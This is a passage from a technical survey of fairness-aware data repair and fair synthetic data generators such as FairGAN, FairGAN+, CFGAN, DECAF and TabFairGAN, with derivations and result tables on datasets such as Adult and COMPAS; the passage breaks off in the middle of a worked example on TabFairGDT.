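The cost table for the 14,695 women and 30,527 men with complete records in Adult has about 449 million entries. According to De-Diego and colleagues, the time to compute a new plan grows with the cube of the number of records, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long. The plan covers only the people used to compute it, so new applicants need a new plan or an extension of the old one.

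To reduce computation, Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, add a penalty that makes the plan smoother, which allows a fast algorithm whose work per step grows only with the square of the number of records. They also compare the barycentre with small random batches of records instead of the whole dataset. Their method ran 2 to 50 times faster than methods that use all the data at once, though the plans it computes are approximations.

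*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) instead trains a neural network, BaryFM, to move records gradually from each group to the barycentre. The paper compares BaryFM with other methods by fitting a logistic regression to each method's fully repaired data. The table gives accuracy, then the disparate impact ratio.

| Dataset | No repair | Standard discrete method | Gradient flow (2025) | BaryFM (2026) |
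|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.8%, 0.51 | 78.8%, 1.02 | 78.7%, 1.03 | 79.7%, 1.01 |
| COMPAS | 69.2%, 0.66 | 67.0%, 1.01 | 65.9%, 0.98 | 67.6%, 1.02 |
| Taiwanese credit | 80.8%, 0.97 | 80.0%, 1.00 | 77.0%, 0.99 | 80.8%, 0.99 |
| NLSY | 83.7%, 0.84 | 81.3%, 0.96 | 81.0%, 1.00 | 82.4%, 1.00 |

NLSY is a US survey with 209,863 records in this version, and the task is to predict whether a person's income is at least the median. On Adult, COMPAS and NLSY, BaryFM brought the ratio close to 1 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, less than either of the other two methods. The credit data was close to parity before any repair, so it is a weak test of how well the methods improve fairness, but it shows that the gradient flow can lower accuracy by almost four percentage points with no real benefit.

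BaryFM's average ratio of 1.01 on Adult has a reported spread of ±0.17, so a single run could easily give 0.85 or 1.18. On NLSY, the ratio is an average over three groups defined by sex and race, each compared with non-Black men, so the ratio for one group could be low even if the average is not. Neural methods are not reliably fair either. Another neural method in the comparison kept its accuracy on Adult but made the ratio worse than it was without repair.

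Montesuma did not test the original remover, which repairs one feature at a time, so the results do not show how much joint repair improves on it. Montesuma also used only one classifier, logistic regression, and a more flexible model might still be able to predict S from the repaired features.

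## Generating new records with FairGAN

The repairs described so far change the features in real people's records. FairGAN instead trains a neural network to generate new records from random numbers. It cannot take a real person's record and repair it, so a bank that trains a classifier on FairGAN's output has to apply the classifier to applicants' original features.

### Generative adversarial networks

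FairGAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into records. The discriminator receives real and generated records and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate and adjusting the generator to make them less accurate. As a formula, with G for the generator and D for the discriminator's estimate:

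min over G, max over D: E_real[log D(record)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(record))]

E is the average over records of that kind. The first term is highest when the estimates for real records are near 1, and the second is highest when the estimates for generated records are near 0.

Suppose married managers over 50 make up 6% of the real records and 2% of the generated ones. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that such a record is real as the real share divided by the sum of the two shares, which here is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The generator can lower the objective by producing more of these records. Once the shares match for every kind of record, the best estimate is always one half, so the discriminator can do no better than chance.

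We can work out what the generator minimises if the discriminator is always optimal. Let p be the real distribution, q the generated one, and m their midpoint, (p + q)/2.

1. The best estimate is p/(p + q), which equals p/2m, so its logarithm is log(p/m) − log 2.
2. The average of log(p/m) over real records is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to m, a measure of how far p is from the midpoint.
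3. The second term of the objective works the same way, with q in place of p.
4. The sum is therefore −2 log 2 plus the two divergences.

Half the sum of the two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap at all. The generator therefore minimises

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(real, generated)

The lowest value is −log 4, which *Game of GANs* (2021) also gives as the value of the game when both networks work optimally.

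*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof of convergence assumes training adjusts the two functions directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of neural networks, so the proof, which depends on convexity, no longer applies.

### A second discriminator

Xu and Zhang set four requirements for generated data. The data should preserve the general relationship between features and outcome and contain no discrimination. Classifiers trained on the data should be both accurate and fair when applied to real people.

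FairGAN's generator receives a value of S along with the random numbers, and produces X and Y to go with it. The first discriminator, D₁, sees X, Y and S and estimates whether the record is real. The second, D₂, sees only X and Y from generated records and estimates whether S is 1. The generator's training works against both, so it has to produce records that look realistic for their group but do not reveal which group that is. The objective is

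min over G, max over D₁ and D₂: V₁ + αV₂

V₁ = E_real[log D₁(X, Y, S)] + E_generated[log(1 − D₁(X, Y, S))]

V₂ = E_generated, S=1[log D₂(X, Y)] + E_generated, S=0[log(1 − D₂(X, Y))]

The fairness weight α is written as λ in the paper. When α is 0, FairGAN is an ordinary GAN that takes S as an input. Higher values put more emphasis on hiding the group.

Training improves the generator by calculating how a slight change in its output would change the discriminator's estimate, but categorical values such as occupation cannot change slightly. Xu and Zhang borrow a solution from medGAN, a generator of patient records described in *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). medGAN uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns a record into a list of continuous numbers and a decoder turns the list back into the record. The generator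 then only has to produce the list, and the decoder converts it into categories.

### The training loop

Training has two stages. The first stage trains the autoencoder on real records to minimise the squared difference between each record and its reconstruction. The second stage repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of real records. Generate a batch of the same size, with values of S in the same proportions as in the real data.
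2. Adjust D₁ to separate the two batches better.
3. Adjust the generator and the decoder to make D₁ worse at separating them.
4. Generate one batch with S = 1 and another of the same size with S = 0.
5. Adjust D₂ to tell these two batches apart.
6. Adjust the generator and the decoder to make D₂ worse at telling them apart.

Steps 3 and 6 must keep updating the decoder because it was trained on the original data and may have learned the differences between the groups. Step 4 draws equal numbers from each group, so D₂ cannot do well by always predicting the larger one.

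For Adult, Xu and Zhang trained the autoencoder for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They then ran 2,000 epochs with D₁ alone and 2,000 more with both discriminators. The networks are small by current standards. The encoder and the decoder each have one hidden layer of 128 units, the generator has two layers of 128, and each discriminator has one of 256 and one of 128. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and set the fairness weight to 1 in the main experiments.

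The researchers converted the attributes in the Adult dataset into 57 yes-or-no columns. Age alone has more than 57 values, so they must have grouped numeric values into ranges. FairGAN can in principle produce continuous values, but this experiment did not test how well it does that.

### Two divergences that conflict

Each half of FairGAN's objective has the same form as an ordinary GAN's. With the best possible discriminators, the generator therefore minimises

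−(1 + α) log 4 + 2 × JSD(real records, generated records) + 2α × JSD(generated S = 1, generated S = 0)

The paper has 2 + α where this formula has 1 + α. The error does not change which generator is best, because the constant does not depend on the generator.

The first divergence is 0 only if the generated data match the real data, including the differences between the groups. The second is 0 only if the generated groups are identical. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that the two cannot both be 0 when the real groups differ. They add that the sum still has a minimum because the divergences are convex, but they do not describe the data generated at that minimum.

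One case is simple enough to solve, although the paper does not do so. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no combination of X and Y occurs in both. The best generator then gives a share a of each group's records the characteristics of the other group, and leaves the rest as they were. With h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a), the two divergences are

JSD(real, generated) = h(a/2) − h(a)/2

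JSD(generated groups) = log 2 − h(a)

At a fairness weight of 1, the sum is lowest when a² − 3a + 1 = 0, so a is about 0.38. Even a perfectly trained FairGAN would then leave 62% of each group's records typical of that group, and the best predictor of S would have a balanced error of 0.38. A weight of 2 raises that error to about 0.44. The error reaches 0.486, the certification threshold for Adult's recorded outcomes, at a weight of roughly 10.

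The best generator in effect swaps records between the two groups and never places a record between them. The disparate impact remover moves everyone towards a midpoint because it measures how far values move. The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores distance, so records midway between the groups count as just as unrealistic as records far from both.

Swapping also leaves the merged dataset unchanged, so a classifier that does not use S would learn the same rule from it as from the real data. In this case, reaching the minimum of FairGAN's objective would not make the classifier any fairer to real people. Real groups usually overlap, which changes the calculation, but the objective contains no term for how a classifier will treat real people.

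### Two naive variants

Xu and Zhang compare FairGAN with the two simple generators that, in effect, shuffle the sex column.

The first is an ordinary GAN that generates only X and Y. It then assigns each record a value of S at random, in the same proportions as in the real data. The second has two discriminators, like FairGAN, but its D₁ does not receive S as input, so training does not push the generator to make the records with S = 0 resemble those of real women. The ideal generator gives both groups the same distribution, the average of the two real ones.

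Both variants bring the risk difference in the data close to 0, but they keep the real relationship between the features and income, as any shuffling of S does. A classifier trained on their records therefore still favours husbands, who are men in the real data.

Xu and Zhang also compare the three generators on a toy dataset with a single feature. One group's values have a mean of 1 and the other's a mean of 3, each with a spread of 0.5. The naive variants give both generated groups the same distribution, with peaks near 1 and 3. FairGAN gives each group roughly a single bell curve, and the two curves have similar means.

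The toy groups barely overlap, so the minimum of FairGAN's objective would be close to the swapping solution, with two humps in each group. The trained network instead produced the bell curves that Xu and Zhang present as evidence that FairGAN has removed the disparate impact, so it evidently did not reach that minimum. This can happen because the convergence proof does not cover real networks. FairGAN's results therefore depend on how training goes as well as on the objective.

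### Results on Adult

For each generator, Xu and Zhang produced five synthetic datasets as large as the real one. They trained three classifiers without the sex column: a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a decision tree at most five levels deep. They used half of the records for training and half for testing.

FairGAN reduced the risk difference in the data themselves from 0.199 to 0.041, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across the five datasets. The naive variants did better on this measure, at 0.003 and 0.006.

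The ranking changes when the classifiers, trained on synthetic data, make predictions about real people. Xu and Zhang emphasise that only this test is meaningful in practice. Each table cell gives the risk difference, then the accuracy.

| Training data | Linear SVM | Curved SVM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.178, 84.7% | 0.179, 84.3% | 0.155, 82.4% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.171, 83.6% | 0.162, 83.4% | 0.164, 81.9% |
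| First naive variant | 0.158, 83.4% | 0.160, 83.4% | 0.151, 82.0% |
| Second naive variant | 0.158, 83.6% | 0.160, 83.5% | 0.159, 81.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.046, 82.2% | 0.053, 81.8% | 0.075, 80.4% |

The conference version by Xu and Zhang gives the accuracy of the linear SVM trained on real data as 86.49% instead of 84.69%. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it is closer to the accuracy of the other classifiers.

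Classifiers trained on data from the naive variants look almost perfectly fair when tested on synthetic data from the same variant. For the first variant, the linear SVM has a risk difference of 0.002 on synthetic records but 0.158 on real ones. For FairGAN, the risk differences are 0.037 and 0.046.

FairGAN's fairness varied widely from one generated dataset to the next. For the linear SVM, the risk difference had a standard deviation of 0.042, almost as large as its average of 0.046. For the decision tree, the standard deviation was 0.064, so a single run could easily have a risk difference of 0.14, hardly better than training on real data. FairGAN users should generate several datasets and test a classifier from each on real records instead of relying on the average.

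The loss in accuracy is larger than it looks, because a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is already right about 75% of the time on Adult. The linear SVM beats that baseline by about 9.5 percentage points when trained on real data and by about 7 points when trained on FairGAN's data, so it loses roughly a quarter of its gain. The decision tree loses slightly more.

The paper does not report the groups' selection rates, so we cannot calculate the disparate impact ratio. A difference of 0.046 satisfies the four-fifths rule only if the classifier selects at least 23% of men. If it selects 20% of men and 15.4% of women, the ratio is 0.77, below the required 0.8.

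Xu and Zhang also tried fairness weights from 0 to 2. As the weight rose, the risk difference fell in both the data and the linear SVM's predictions about real people, while accuracy declined slightly. They did not test higher weights, so it is unclear how far this trade-off continues.

The FairGAN paper measures realism by the distance between the real and generated distributions. With S excluded, this distance was 0.0233 for FairGAN, 0.0231 for the ordinary GAN, and 0.0226 and 0.0227 for the naive variants. Although these distances are nearly the same, classifiers trained on FairGAN's data were much fairer than those trained on the other generated data, so the measure evidently does not capture the change that made them fairer.

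### How much the features still reveal

A linear SVM's balanced error in predicting sex rose from 0.154 on the real features to 0.386 on the features FairGAN generated. Xu and Zhang conclude that the remaining disparate impact is small.

The result is less favourable under the certification test's threshold of 1/2 − b/8, which Xu and Zhang do not apply. An error of 0.386 passes only if the classifier selects more than 91% of women. A balanced error of 0.386 also means some rule selects the two generated groups at rates at least 23 percentage points apart. The gap might be larger with a more flexible predictor than a linear SVM.

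The remaining information about sex may result from the objective rather than from a failure of training. In the simple case of two groups that never overlap, the best possible result at a fairness weight of 1 was 0.38. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since Adult's groups overlap and differ in size, but their closeness suggests that longer training at the same weight would not hide sex much better.

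### From synthetic people to real ones

If FairGAN had succeeded completely, its generated features would contain no information about S, and a classifier trained on them would select synthetic women and synthetic men at equal rates. It might not select real women and men at equal rates, because their features still differ between the groups. This leaves a gap in Xu and Zhang's argument that such a classifier can achieve parity on real people.

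A calculation with the toy data can show how serious this is. It is not in the paper, and it adds an outcome, which the toy data lack. Suppose favourable outcomes go with values below 2, and a classifier learns a cut-off at 2 from generated data in which both groups have the same distribution, centred on 2. The cut-off selects half of each group in the synthetic data, so the risk difference is 0. In the real data, it selects about 98% of the group with a mean of 1 and about 2% of the group with a mean of 3, a risk difference of about 0.95. These figures assume that the spread of 0.5 is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the shares in the real data are about 92% and 8%.

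Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), two of whom went on to develop FairGAN, had already shown in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* that the gap in a classifier's predictions equals the gap in the recorded outcomes plus a term for the classifier's errors. Suppose 25% of men and 25% of women have a favourable outcome in the repaired data. If the classifier wrongly selects 5% of all men and wrongly rejects another 5%, it selects 25% of men. If it wrongly selects 2% of all women and wrongly rejects 10%, it selects 17% of women, so the predictions have a gap of eight percentage points even though the repaired data have none.

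One can measure and correct this second term on the training data. But as Zhang and colleagues explain, the result holds for new people only if the repair changed only the outcomes. If it also changed the features, new people come from a different population than the one the classifier learned from.

They tested this on artificial data modelled on Adult, with a risk difference of 0.13. A version of the disparate impact remover reduced the difference in the training data to about 0.001. The original remover does not change the outcomes, Y, so this version must have done so. They then trained a decision tree and corrected its errors on the repaired data. The tree's predictions for new people with unrepaired features still had a risk difference of 0.09 to 0.11. Massaging, which changes only outcomes, left a difference of about 0.015 after the same correction.

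Other experiments had similar results. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) trained classifiers on four datasets from which an earlier method had removed almost all discrimination. The Adult dataset had the least remaining discrimination of the four, but the classifiers trained on it discriminated the most.

Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, in *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, found the same with TabFairGAN, a later generator that replaces the second discriminator with a penalty. The synthetic data came close to parity, but classifiers trained on them were still unfair to real people for most penalty settings. When the penalty was very large, this gap disappeared, but only because the generator was producing little except the most common outcome.

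van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, build the distinction into their definition of fairness. Generated data count as fair only if the best classifier trained on them is fair when applied to the real population. For statistical parity, they prove that this holds if the generated outcome depends directly only on features that are unrelated to S among real people. FairGAN's second discriminator does not check this condition, since it never sees a real record.

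Testing on real people has since become standard in careful work. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) measures every gap on held-out real records, so a generator cannot score well by producing a fairer synthetic population. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) warns that a model trained on debiased data "may appear fair while operating in a biased world".

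### Why FairGAN still helped on Adult

If independence in the generated data does not guarantee a fairer classifier, it cannot by itself explain the fall from 0.178 to 0.046. The classifiers were not given S, so they can only have become fairer because the relationship between X and Y was different in the generated data.

In a made-up example with one feature, half of the people are men, 60% of the men are husbands, and husbands are much more likely to have high incomes. The table compares the real data with two generated versions to show the kind of change that helps.

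| | Real | Groups merged | Outcomes evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men recorded as husbands | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Women recorded as husbands | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| High earners among husbands | 70% | 70% | 28% |
| High earners among everyone else | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Risk difference in the data | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule a classifier learns | select husbands | select husbands | ignore this column |

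In the merged version, both X and Y are independent of S, as FairGAN is designed to ensure, but the classifier selects 60% of real men and no real women. In the other version, the features reveal sex as clearly as before but no longer help predict income, so a classifier must rely on other columns, such as education.

FairGAN's output on Adult probably lies between these two versions. Its features still reveal sex to some extent, but nearly equal shares of men and women are high earners. The second discriminator sees Y as well as X, so it directly pushes the generator to even out the outcomes. If records that still look female have high incomes about as often as records that look male, features such as "husband" become much less useful for predicting income. Some other columns in Adult, including education and age, help to predict income without revealing much about sex, so a classifier can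 ignore the proxies and remain fairly accurate. This explanation is a conjecture, because Xu and Zhang did not examine which features their classifiers used.

*Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* offers some support for it. Its method equalises the outcome probabilities that a generator has learned for each group. The paper reports that models trained on the resulting data make fair predictions at every cut-off, even for people from the original, biased data. This seems to conflict with the negative results above, but the method repairs the outcomes, and that kind of repair can carry over to real people.

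Some of the improvement may have come from the classifiers getting worse. Noisy training data weaken every relationship, including the unfair ones, and a classifier that selects almost nobody has a risk difference near 0. Golob and colleagues tested this with two newer kinds of generator on 11 datasets by randomly scrambling the generated outcomes until a classifier's AUC fell as much as it had under the fairness method. Scrambling alone produced 96% to 98% of the reduction in the gap achieved by a method aiming for parity, and 75% to 82% of the reduction achieved by a milder method.

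Nobody seems to have tested whether randomly scrambling outcomes would produce the same fairness as FairGAN at the same accuracy. If it did, FairGAN's second discriminator would be unnecessary, and the test would be easy to add. Noise probably explains less of FairGAN's improvement than it does in the experiments by Golob and colleagues, because FairGAN lost much less accuracy. In their experiments, the strictest method left classifiers near chance on the Adult dataset.

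### Later tests of FairGAN

Two later studies on Adult found a smaller benefit than the original paper did.

| Study | Classifier | Risk difference, real training data | Risk difference, FairGAN data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhang, 2018 | linear SVM | 0.178 | 0.046 |
| Xu and Zhang, 2019 | logistic regression | 0.183 | 0.090 |
| van Breugel and colleagues, 2021 | neural network | 0.180 | 0.097 |

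The 2019 figures come from a follow-up in which Xu and Zhang introduce FairGAN+, which trains a classifier along with the generator. They concede that FairGAN cannot guarantee fair classification, and that its assumption that fair data lead to fair classifiers "does not always hold". The risk difference of 0.090 exceeds 0.05, their limit for a fair classifier. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.6%.

The follow-up also measured error rates, which FairGAN does not aim to equalise. Among high earners, the classifier trained on real data correctly identified men 10 percentage points more often than women. Training on FairGAN's data widened this gap to 15 points, putting high-earning women at a greater disadvantage relative to men. Among people who were not high earners, the gap in how often men and women were wrongly classified as high earners shrank from 7.5 points to 3.6.

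Van Breugel and colleagues trained a neural network on FairGAN's data and it reached an AUC of 0.766, compared with 0.807 on the original data. They also tested a more stable type of ordinary GAN, which reached 0.798 with a risk difference of 0.189. FairGAN therefore reduced the risk difference by about half, and part of its loss in AUC came from the fairness requirement rather than from the use of synthetic data.

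The three studies used different classifiers, so their results do not contradict one another outright. But logistic regression and a linear SVM are similar models, so I would not expect the gap to double between them. Chance could account for much of the difference, given standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.022. As a single estimate, FairGAN probably halves the risk difference on Adult, whereas the original result suggests a three-quarters reduction.

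All of these figures come from one dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. In the original paper, Xu and Zhang did not compare FairGAN with the disparate impact remover, on the grounds that the remover works only on numerical attributes. They could still have compared the two on Adult's numerical columns, and Adler and colleagues had extended the remover to unordered categories two years earlier. Without such a test, the paper cannot show that generating new records works better than repairing existing ones.

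## Choosing among later fair data generators

FairGAN is designed to keep the features and outcome together from revealing S, but classifiers trained on its records still favour men to some degree. Most later generators have a narrower aim. Some remove only the effects of sex that pass through particular features, while others change only the outcome. The required input also varies, from just S and Y to a complete diagram of which columns cause which.

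### A classifier trained with the generator

Xu, Yuan and colleagues designed FairGAN+ to produce a fair classifier as well as fair records. It adds a classifier and a third discriminator to FairGAN. The generator receives both S and Y, drawn separately in their real proportions, and produces only X. The first two discriminators work as before. The third learns to predict S from the classifier's predictions alone, while the classifier learns to predict income accurately and to make S hard to predict from its output. If the aim is equalized odds instead of parity, the third discriminator also receives the recorded outcome, so it compares predictions for men and women with the same income level.

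The table shows results for real people in Adult. Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method, so it does not generate data. It trains a classifier against a network that predicts S.

| Classifier | Risk difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 0.183 | 84.5% |
| Trained on FairGAN's records | 0.090 | 82.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.076 | 79.0% |
| FairGAN+, aiming for parity | 0.014 | 81.8% |

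With the equalized-odds version of FairGAN+, the classifier correctly identified high-earning men and women at rates 3 percentage points apart, down from 10, and its accuracy was 82.2%.

FairGAN+ improves the classifier, but its records are not clearly better than FairGAN's. A linear SVM predicts sex from the parity version's features with a balanced error of 0.387, compared with 0.386 for FairGAN. The risk difference in the records is lower, at 0.011 instead of 0.041, which Xu, Yuan and colleagues credit to the second discriminator. But a generator without that discriminator reached 0.012 in the same experiment, because it also draws S and Y independently. Nobody trained a separate classifier on FairGAN+'s records, so someone who receives only the records has no evidence that they are an improvement. FairGAN+ suits an organisation that wants one finished classifier, but it gives up the main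 advantage of pre-processing, the freedom to train any model on the data.

### Removing chosen effects of sex

Women may be admitted to a university less often than men because they apply to more competitive courses. Some people would accept that difference and object only to a direct preference for men. A generator can separate the effect of course choice from that of direct preference if it has a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

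CFGAN, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, has a small network for each column. Each network receives random numbers and the values of that column's direct causes. CFGAN runs two copies of this generator with the same weights and the same random numbers:

1. The first copy generates sex along with everything else, and a discriminator compares its records with real ones.
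2. The second copy sets sex to male and then to female, and generates the rest of the record each time.
3. Another discriminator looks at the resulting incomes and tries to tell which sex the generator had set.
4. The shared weights change until that discriminator fails, at which point setting sex no longer affects income.

To remove only the effect of sex that passes through marital status, the second copy uses the changed value of sex along the routes through marital status and one fixed value along every other route.

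On the Adult dataset, CFGAN reduced the effect of sex on income through marital status from 0.175 to 0.003. A version aimed at the total effect reduced that effect from 0.194 to 0.010. FairGAN reduced the total effect to 0.002, but its records were almost three times as far from the real data as CFGAN's, measured by chi-squared distance. CFGAN's records were about as close to the real data as those of a causal generator not designed for fairness.

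These effects were measured in the generated records. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on those records but reported only their accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the classifiers treat real women and men equally. The researchers also simplified the data to two values per column. The paper reports 65,123 records in Adult, 16,281 more than the dataset contains. Adult's standard test file is that size, so the researchers probably included it twice.

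DECAF, by van Breugel and colleagues, also has a network for each column, but it is trained to reproduce the real data, with no fairness objective. The user removes arrows only when generating records. To remove the arrow from sex to income, DECAF gives the income network a randomly drawn sex but leaves the sex in the record unchanged. One trained model can therefore produce several datasets that meet different definitions of fairness.

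The table shows three possible sets of cuts on Adult. A neural network learned from each generated dataset and made predictions about real people.

| Training data | AUC | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, direct effect of sex on income cut | 0.765 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, effects cut except through accepted features | 0.769 | 0.039 |
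| DECAF, every link between income and features related to sex cut | 0.672 | 0.001 |

The first two sets of cuts gave about the same AUC as FairGAN and roughly half its risk difference. The strictest set achieved parity, but its AUC was 11 points lower than with no cuts, because income could then depend directly only on features unrelated to sex, and Adult has few useful features of that kind.

The result for the direct effect is surprisingly good, given that the CFGAN paper reports no direct discrimination to remove in Adult. Golob and colleagues later found that the same cut reduced the gap by only 0.02 in GANs and 0.001 in diffusion models. They drew their causal graph by hand, whereas van Breugel and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study that estimated it from the data. The different graphs may explain why the results differ, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to rely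 on that cut alone.

Both methods depend on the graph. If the graph omits the link between sex and marital status, for example, DECAF will leave the effect of marital status on income in place. DECAF also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. An algorithm can estimate a graph from the data. For parity, it can get the direction of some arrows wrong as long as it correctly identifies which features are related to S. Removing only some routes is more demanding. The user has to decide which features are acceptable, and reasonable people could disagree about occupation or weekly hours.

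### The same cuts in newer generators

Golob and colleagues added DECAF's cuts to ten generators of four kinds and tested them in 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS. Six offered differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output, usually by adding noise.

Marginals-based generators count how often pairs of values occur together, add noise to the counts for privacy, and produce records that match the noisy counts. To make a cut, they never count a pair of columns that would connect S to Y by a forbidden route, so they need only a list of acceptable features, not a causal graph. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data in small steps, then turn pure noise into new values. TabPFN, a network pretrained on many tables, predicts a column from the others using the real rows as examples. The table gives the AUC and then the risk difference of classifiers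 tested on real records from Adult, for whichever protected attribute had the largest gap.

| Kind of generator | No cuts | Accepted features only | All routes from S to Y cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 0.794, 0.210 | 0.737, 0.125 | 0.640, 0.103 |
| Causal GAN, including DECAF | 0.770, 0.164 | 0.612, 0.036 | 0.535, 0.018 |
| Causal diffusion | 0.805, 0.159 | 0.622, 0.039 | 0.493, 0.025 |
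| Causal TabPFN | 0.846, 0.200 | 0.655, 0.081 | 0.489, 0.056 |

The cuts work in every kind of generator, but they reduce the usefulness of the records much more than in the original DECAF experiment. With all routes cut, classifiers trained on diffusion or TabPFN records do no better than guessing on Adult, so their small gaps have no practical value. TabPFN produces the most useful records before any cuts, but their usefulness also falls the most when the cuts are strict.

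The marginals-based generators kept more accuracy but also more of the gap. Golob and colleagues estimate that the milder cut lowers AUC per arrow about 2.5 times as much in a causal generator as in a marginals-based one. A causal generator learns to use the arrow before the user removes it, and then has to handle combinations of values that were absent from its training data. A marginals-based generator is trained without the forbidden pair.

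Adding privacy did not make the cuts less effective. However, when Golob and colleagues gave DECAF a differentially private discriminator, as van Breugel and colleagues had suggested, the generator gave every record the same outcome in 47% of runs. Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model solved the problem. Golob and colleagues also mention a 2025 method that prompts a large language model to produce fair records, but they did not test it.

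### Penalising the gap in outcomes

A simpler approach needs no causal graph and acts only on the rate of favourable outcomes. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to images. Its generator receives S and produces an image and an outcome. One part of the generator's objective makes S hard to guess from the outcome, while another rewards images from which S is easy to recognise. Unlike FairGAN, it is therefore not trained to hide the group in the features.

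In one experiment, the images were celebrity portraits, S was sex, and Y was whether paid labellers had marked the person as attractive. The paper reports that "demographic parity" improved from 0.045 to 0.026, but these numbers are differences between the groups' error rates. The selection rates can be calculated from the paper's other figures. A classifier trained on real images called 71% of women and 21% of men attractive, while one trained on generated images called 71% of women and 32% of men attractive. The risk difference therefore fell only from about 0.50 to 0.39, and the overall error rose from 20% to 29%.

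Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, brought the approach to tables. They replaced the discriminator with a critic, which gives each record a score for realism instead of a probability. This kind of GAN, known as a Wasserstein GAN, reduces the earth mover distance between real and generated data and tends to train more stably. Training has two phases. In the first, the generator learns only to produce realistic records. In the second, it minimises

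−(average critic score) + α × [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)]

where the probabilities refer to generated records and α is the fairness weight. On Adult, the first phase lasted 170 epochs and the second 30, with α set to 0.5.

The penalty does not use an absolute value, so the objective keeps falling past parity, when women overtake men and the bracket becomes negative. Only the critic and the short second phase limit this. The risk difference in the generated Adult records averaged 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.027 over five runs, so some runs may well have favoured women. On COMPAS, the standard deviation was 0.102.

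### TabFairGAN against the disparate impact remover

Rajabi and Garibay make the direct comparison with the remover that the FairGAN paper lacks. They trained a decision tree on each method's output and tested it on real records. They set the remover's repair level to 0.999, except on the bank data, where they used 0.9. Each cell gives the tree's accuracy, then the risk difference in its predictions with the standard deviation of that difference.

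| Dataset and S | Accuracy with real data | TabFairGAN | Disparate impact remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 81.6% | 77.3%, 0.082 ± 0.038 | 79.3%, 0.121 ± 0.024 |
| Bank marketing, age | 87.9% | 85.4%, 0.060 ± 0.056 | 77.6%, 0.050 ± 0.017 |
| COMPAS, race | 90.3% | 86.0%, 0.208 ± 0.072 | 89.3%, 0.205 ± 0.055 |
| Law school, race | 85.4% | 84.7%, 0.153 ± 0.072 | 89.2%, 0.289 ± 0.057 |

Only the law school data show a clear difference in fairness, in TabFairGAN's favour. On Adult, TabFairGAN had the smaller gap, but the two methods' results overlapped across runs, and its tree was only about one percentage point more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. Its large lead in accuracy on the bank data means little because about 88% of those customers did not take up the bank's offer, so always predicting "no" would have been more accurate than both methods.

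On COMPAS, where Y was the tool's own risk score, neither method helped much. The column recording a person's level of supervision has a correlation of 0.76 with that score. TabFairGAN almost equalised the outcomes in its generated records, leaving a gap of 0.009, but a decision tree trained on them could still learn to rely on the supervision column and apply the same rule to real people.

Problems with the comparison make it hard to name a winner. Rajabi and Garibay also compare the risk difference in the data themselves, where TabFairGAN looks far better, but the remover deliberately leaves Y unchanged. The paper reports that the remover reduced this difference in the COMPAS data from 0.258 to 0.119. It cannot have done so without changing Y, so the datasets must have differed in some other way. Such a difference might also explain why repair seemed to raise accuracy on the law school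 data. The trees trained on repaired features were apparently tested on unrepaired ones, which puts the remover at a disadvantage.

### Changing the outcome last

TabularARGN and TabFairGDT generate one column at a time, basing each on the columns before it, and apply the fairness adjustment only when generating Y. TabularARGN, a commercial product of Mostly AI, is a neural network that first converts every column into categories. At the last step, it aligns the groups' outcome probabilities for all records. It builds on the method in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*.

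TabFairGDT, by Panagiotou and colleagues, uses decision trees instead. It draws the first column from the real values. For each later column, it trains a tree on the real data, sends each synthetic record down the tree to a leaf, and draws a value at random from those of the real people in that leaf. It generates sex after all the other features, and the outcome last.

The tree for the outcome sees X but not S. TabFairGDT labels each leaf "high income" or "low income" by majority, then looks for labels whose reversal would reduce the gap between the groups at the least cost in accuracy. Suppose men and women are equally numerous, and two leaves look like this:

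| | Leaf A | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all men in the leaf | 20% | 15% |
| Share of all women in the leaf | 5% | 3% |
| High earners in the leaf | 80% | 55% |
| Reduction in the gap if relabelled | 15 points | 12 points |
| Loss of accuracy if relabelled | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

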